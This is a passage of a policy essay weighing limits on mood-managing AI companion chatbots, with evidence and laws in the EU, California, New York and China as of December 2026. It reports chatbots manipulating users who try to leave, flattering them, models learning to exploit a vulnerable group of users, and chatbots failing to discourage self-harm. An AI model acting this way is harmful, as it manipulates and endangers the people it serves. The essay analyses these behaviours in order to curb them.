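An app that lets users set the target would ask what they want help with, store the answer in their own words and show its reason each time it acts. The man who stopped phoning his brother might have seen "Playing this because you usually feel guilty on Sundays", and could have told the app not to change that feeling. The app would need to ask again every month or so, because people's goals change.

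Setting their own emotional targets takes users a little effort, and some will choose badly. A depressed person may ask for too little. Someone with an eating disorder may want help to stop being bothered by hunger, so an app has to refuse some goals. The case for this limit rests on argument, since no trial appears to have compared targets chosen by users with those chosen by a company. A settings page also doesn't reveal what the system's training rewarded. Outside testers could find out more by posing as users with different goals and checking whether the app treats them differently.

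There is better evidence for limiting what an app does when someone tries to leave. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative replies to a goodbye make people stay longer. Under this limit, the app could say goodbye once and then send nothing more. Users would lose almost nothing, except that "goodbye" can be a suicidal person's last message, so a chatbot that has detected signs of danger should ask about it.

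### Acting on request, or rarely

A system that waits for the user to ask can't send false alarms. A system that acts unprompted can send fewer of them by requiring stronger evidence, but current sensors limit how well this works. The watch in the earlier example checks its wearer 50 times a day, five of them at moments that warrant help. If it has the average accuracy that the *EmoPhone* study found in daily life, the same rough calculation as before shows that raising its specificity from 80% to 95% cuts false alarms from nine a day to about two. But the watch then catches only one in ten of the moments that warrant help, and about 82% of its alerts are still wrong.

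Waiting for users to ask also has a drawback, because some people who need help won't ask for it. However, unrequested help often fails to reach them too. People in the London trial were more likely to ignore a prompt when stressed, and sensor-triggered prompts have not clearly worked better than scheduled ones, so users may lose little if an app stops trying to detect when they need help.

A reasonable compromise is to let people decide in advance, while they are calm, when the app may offer help unprompted. A presenter, for example, might allow it only on the evening before a talk. The evidence for this limit comes mostly from observational studies of emotion detectors. No trial seems to have compared unprompted help with help on request.

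### Teaching skills and tapering off

Tapering means reducing help on a planned schedule as the user learns to manage without it. An app might send daily exercises for a month, then weekly ones, then none, while still answering whenever the user writes. This is meant to keep the user from becoming unable to calm down without the app.

Training can change how people regulate their emotions, but no trial has compared a chatbot that teaches these skills with one that only comforts, or compared gradually reducing use with continuing it. Gradually reducing use is therefore a sensible idea supported mostly by argument.

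Tapering toward a planned end would hurt people who use a chatbot for company. An 85-year-old widower who chats for half an hour each evening isn't working toward a goal, so tapering would take away his company without helping him. People with recurrent depression may also need help again after a good year. It would be fairer to taper only the contact that the app starts. The case for a planned end is strongest for apps that promise treatment, since they claim to make people better.

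### Training on more than momentary approval

Developers could follow this limit without giving up ratings. They could combine a rating given straight after a reply with another from the next morning, a report on whether the advice worked, and a check some months later, so that no single quick reaction determines what the chatbot learns. They would also need to test the trained model on different kinds of user, because an average over all users could easily hide harm to a small group, like the one that Williams and colleagues' models learned to exploit.

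Those simulations and the randomized experiments by Cheng and colleagues on flattery support the limit. Neither shows how much better people would fare with a chatbot trained on long-term results. Denton and colleagues observe that current methods mostly train models away from bad behaviour instead of towards good results for users. Ifländer and colleagues add that researchers can't measure long-term effects just by asking people at the time, because people don't always recognise what a system is doing to them.

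This limit would make conversations less agreeable for users. People tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side, so the first company to adopt the limit could lose customers to its rivals. That risk is an argument for a rule that binds all companies.

### A cap on relationship-seeking

A cap on relationship-seeking has the most direct experimental support of any limit here, because Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots with different levels of it for a month. Under a cap, a chatbot could still be kind and remember the name of a user's sister, but it wouldn't claim to have missed the user or to feel hurt when the user leaves. Kirk and colleagues have already scored 100 models on this behaviour, so an outside body could probably measure whether a product stays below the cap.

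A cap might prevent some of the cases in which people come to want an AI more while liking it less. It would also make chatbots less likeable and engaging, and leave people feeling less understood. Because the trial detected no average effect on health, a cap would probably reduce users' pleasure somewhat without changing most users' health.

The trial doesn't identify a safe level of warmth, because its main results compare all the warmer versions with all the colder ones. Very low levels also have a drawback, because saying goodbye was more likely to upset people who had the coldest version. A modest default that adults can raise after reading about the risks would respect the wishes of those who want a companion. The evidence for teenagers is much weaker because all the participants were adults, so a stricter cap for teenagers would be a precaution.

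### Checking on contact and enjoyment

An app could ask once a month how often the user has seen friends or family, whether she still enjoys the things she used to, and whether upsetting things still upset her. It would then show her how her answers compare with her earlier ones. The questions would require her consent, so she could refuse them and keep using the app.

The evidence for asking about human contact is fairly good, because it includes the randomized trial in which people gave up AI and the survey of Character.AI users. The case for asking about enjoyment rests only on an analogy with antidepressants.

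Some users will find questions about their contact with other people intrusive, and a person who likes living alone may feel judged. The answers are also commercially valuable, because a user with nobody else to talk to is unlikely to cancel her subscription. The company would therefore have to keep them out of marketing and training. If the user's contact with other people falls, the app could suggest that she phone her sister. Cutting off her access to the app would be a mistake, because she may have moved to a new city and need more company for a while.

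### Passing people in crisis to humans

In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots often neither discouraged self-harm nor pointed to outside help. A crisis rule could require a chatbot to give a hotline number, connect the user to a trained person, or contact a relative. The harm from a false alarm would differ greatly among these responses.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a real risk of suicide, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts would be right. Showing a hotline number to 999 people who don't need it does little harm. Phoning 999 families would frighten many of them, and some teenagers have good reason to fear their parents. Teenagers would also soon learn not to mention dark thoughts to a chatbot.

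It would be better for the chatbot to ask directly about suicide and bring in a person if the answer confirms the danger. That requires staff to be available overnight, which costs far more than displaying a hotline number. The evidence that a rule is needed comes from those logs and is observational. No trial appears to have compared a hotline number with a direct handover, so the choice between them rests on argument.

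### Keeping emotion data from advertisers and employers

A company that knows when a user feels worst could sell a lender or a betting site access to the user at that moment. This limit would ban using emotion data to target advertising, and would stop an employer from seeing any individual's data even if the employer pays for the app. It would have to cover guesses as well as records, because a label such as "probably lonely" can do the same damage as the conversation it was inferred from.

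The case for limiting the sharing of emotional data rests mostly on argument, along with surveys of workers who feared emotion-reading systems. But this limit needs less evidence than most, because users lose so little by it. Telling an advertiser that the presenter is nervous doesn't help her app comfort her. The main drawback is that an app funded by advertising might start to charge, which would exclude some people who can't afford a therapist either. The limit could still allow sharing that helps the user, for example with her doctor, if she agrees to each use separately.

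### Warning users before a companion changes or closes

A fair warning would give users a few weeks' notice, a description of what will change, a copy of their conversations and the chance to say goodbye. Where possible, the company could keep the old version running for a while.

The evidence that sudden change hurts users is observational. Ifländer and colleagues describe an experiment built around Replika's policy change, in which users saw the altered companion as a different entity, mourned the old one and thought less of its replacement. They also describe users left with an "ambiguous loss", one that has no clear ending and that other people may not recognise. Many people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues chose to say goodbye to their AI, so users would probably value that part of the limit.

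No trial has tested whether advance notice reduces distress. Notice could prolong distress, since sadness about endings in that trial rose mostly as the last day approached. A notice period would also be dangerous if it delayed urgent repairs. A company that discovers its chatbot is encouraging self-harm should change it the same day and explain afterwards.

### "This is an AI" reminders and session limits

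The limit lawmakers have adopted most readily is a reminder that the user is talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores argues that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

Ifländer and colleagues doubt that stating a fact can correct an emotional state. They cite 2020 research by Weiyan Shi and colleagues in which some users still believed a chatbot was human after being told it wasn't. With companion chatbots, though, confusion is rarely the main problem. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues point out in *Feeling Machines* (2025) that people can form deep attachments while fully aware that they are talking to a machine. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine therefore mostly tells these users what they already know.

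Other results also suggest that information alone is weak protection. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that an AI had written a reply did not protect their judgement. In the formal model of delusional spiralling, a rational user remained vulnerable even after a warning. These results don't rule out a benefit from reminders that appear every few hours, because none of this work tested them.

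Reminding users that their AI companion is not human might even backfire by making lonely users feel lonelier, such as a woman who writes to her companion at two in the morning because nobody else is awake. This is a guess, but a trial could easily test it by showing the reminder to a random half of users and asking all of them the next day how they feel.

Break reminders usually appear only after two or three hours of continuous use, which is a clear weakness. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, so such a reminder would rarely have appeared. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes every night spends about 120 hours a year with it and never triggers one. A monthly summary of total use would fit that pattern better.

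Session limits go further by ending the conversation. The link between heavy use and loneliness in that trial doesn't show that shorter sessions would help. The experiment in which people gave up AI doesn't show this either, because it tested a complete ban rather than a limit of an hour a day. A fixed limit could also cut someone off in the middle of a panic attack or send them to another app. Adults could set their own limits, but no limit should end a conversation about suicide.

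### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A similar ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Because the harm must be significant, a chatbot that keeps a user for another minute would probably be allowed, while one that talked a suicidal user out of calling for help might be banned.

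The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education took effect on the same date, with exemptions for medical and safety uses. Ifländer and colleagues explain that the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces or heart rate. It would therefore not cover an employer's chatbot that infers workers' moods from what they type.

Providers must also make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The law firm COBALT confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, despite the EU's July amendments to the Act. Those amendments did delay the stricter duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include emotion recognition systems outside the banned settings. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Two new bans took effect this month, but they cover sexual images of real people and child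 abuse material and have little bearing on mood management.

European data law leaves gaps as well. Uğuz notes that the General Data Protection Regulation covers emotion data only when it is personal data, and that not all emotion data receives the extra protection for sensitive categories. In *Emotional privacy*, Prégent (2026) observes that the AI Act justifies its limits on emotion recognition chiefly by the technology's unreliability and how companies handle data. If those were the only reasons, more accurate systems would weaken the case for the limits, even though accurate readings can also cause harm.

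#### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. It must publish details of a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that the chatbot is an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

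An early draft of the law was much closer to the limits proposed here. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. It would also have required the three-hour reminder for every user. The enacted law dropped the first requirement and kept the reminder only for minors.

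In September 2026, California's governor signed another law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. It probably doesn't apply yet, because California laws normally take effect the following January. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version also dealt with overly sycophantic replies to children and advertising during their conversations.

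New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell every user, adult or minor, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though only once a day, and repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. They must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue. In both states, operators can meet the referral duty by giving the user a hotline number, and no human has to join the conversation.

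#### China

China's measures on human-like interactive AI, in force since 15 July 2026, go furthest. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools that don't. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the measures in English, and the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated the full text into Japanese. The main duties that bear on mood management are these:

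- Providers may not cater to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships.
- They may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.
- They must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to prevent it.
- They must remind anyone who uses the service continuously to watch the time after every two hours. Users who show signs of dependence must also see a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI.
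- They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.
- They need consent to give conversation data to third parties, and separate consent to train on sensitive personal data, unless a law provides otherwise.
- They must announce in advance that a service will close, or publish a notice promptly if that is impossible.

If a user is clearly in mortal danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, so users have to supply those contact details when they register.

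One duty requires providers to manage users' moods. When a provider notices extreme mood swings, it must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. That is sensible in a panic attack, but the packer's fury about the conveyor might also count as an extreme mood swing. Whether the rule served her would depend on whether "help" included someone who could replace the conveyor's guard.

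Enforcement may also be difficult, because regulators have to decide how much agreement is too much. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), equal to two days of penalties at New York's maximum rate. Authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a much stronger threat to a large company. Latham & Watkins considers the measures unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

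Dong and Wang (2026), in a Chinese law journal, criticise the measures for defining vulnerable groups by only one criterion and propose adding mental state. The current rules give special protection to children and older people, so they could miss a 30-year-old with psychosis. But providers would have to assess users' mental state to apply this criterion, which means collecting more of the data that other limits try to restrict.

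#### What the laws leave out

None of the rules in force in these places requires a company to wait for a request before acting, taper its help, check whether users still enjoy things or let users choose the target state. China's measures restrict dependence and some uses of training data, but they don't stop a company from training on momentary approval when users consent. They require notice of a closure, but a company could still change a companion's character overnight.

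The data rules are also narrower than the limit users need. A ban on passing conversations to third parties may not affect a company that runs both the chatbot and the advertising business, because the company could use what it knows about a user's mood without giving the data to anyone else.

### What developers say they do

Some developers have adopted parts of these limits voluntarily. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to discourage replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. OpenAI also supported SB 1119, and Lecher quotes it as saying that the law combines strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools".

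Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support while encouraging the person to have other good sources of support. It also allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, which is similar to asking whether someone would still accept an influence if she understood it. The companion app Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, which is a stricter limit than a cap on relationship-seeking.

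These commitments are useful because outsiders can compare them with what the models do. But a written rule doesn't show how a model behaves in the fiftieth conversation with a lonely user, and the developer can rewrite it at any time. A developer could make its policy on reliance more credible by following users for several months, including those who stop using the product, and publishing the results.

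### The limits compared

The grades in this table refer to the best evidence for each limit, and the last column covers only rules in force in the EU, California, New York and China.

| Limit | Best evidence | Main cost to users | Law in force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets the target | Argument | Some people choose harmful goals | None |
| The user can leave without resistance | Randomized experiment on replies to goodbyes | Almost none, if the chatbot still checks for suicide risk | China |
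| The system acts on request or at a high threshold | Observational studies of detectors | Misses people who won't ask | None |
| It teaches skills and tapers | Trials of skills training, but none of tapering | Less company for people who want it | None |
| It doesn't train on momentary approval alone | Simulations, and randomized experiments on what users prefer | Less agreeable replies | None directly; China bans catering that induces dependence |
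| Relationship-seeking has a cap | Randomized month-long trial | Less likeable chatbots | China in part, including a ban on virtual partners for minors |
| It checks human contact, with consent | Randomized trial of giving up AI, and a survey | Intrusive questions | None |
| It checks emotional reactivity, with consent | Argument | Intrusive questions | None |
| People in crisis reach humans | Observational study of chat logs | False alarms and lost privacy | California and New York require referral; China requires intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
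| Advertisers and employers can't get emotion data | Argument and surveys | Some free apps may charge | EU and China in part |
| Users get a warning before changes or closure | Observational studies of grief | Possible delay to safety repairs | China, for closure only |
| "This is an AI" reminders | Argument; related experiments suggest weak effects | Interruptions, and possibly more loneliness | All four, with different triggers |
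| Session limits | Correlations with heavy use, and a trial of giving up AI entirely | May cut people off when they need help | Break reminders for minors in California; two-hour reminders and optional time limits for minors in China |
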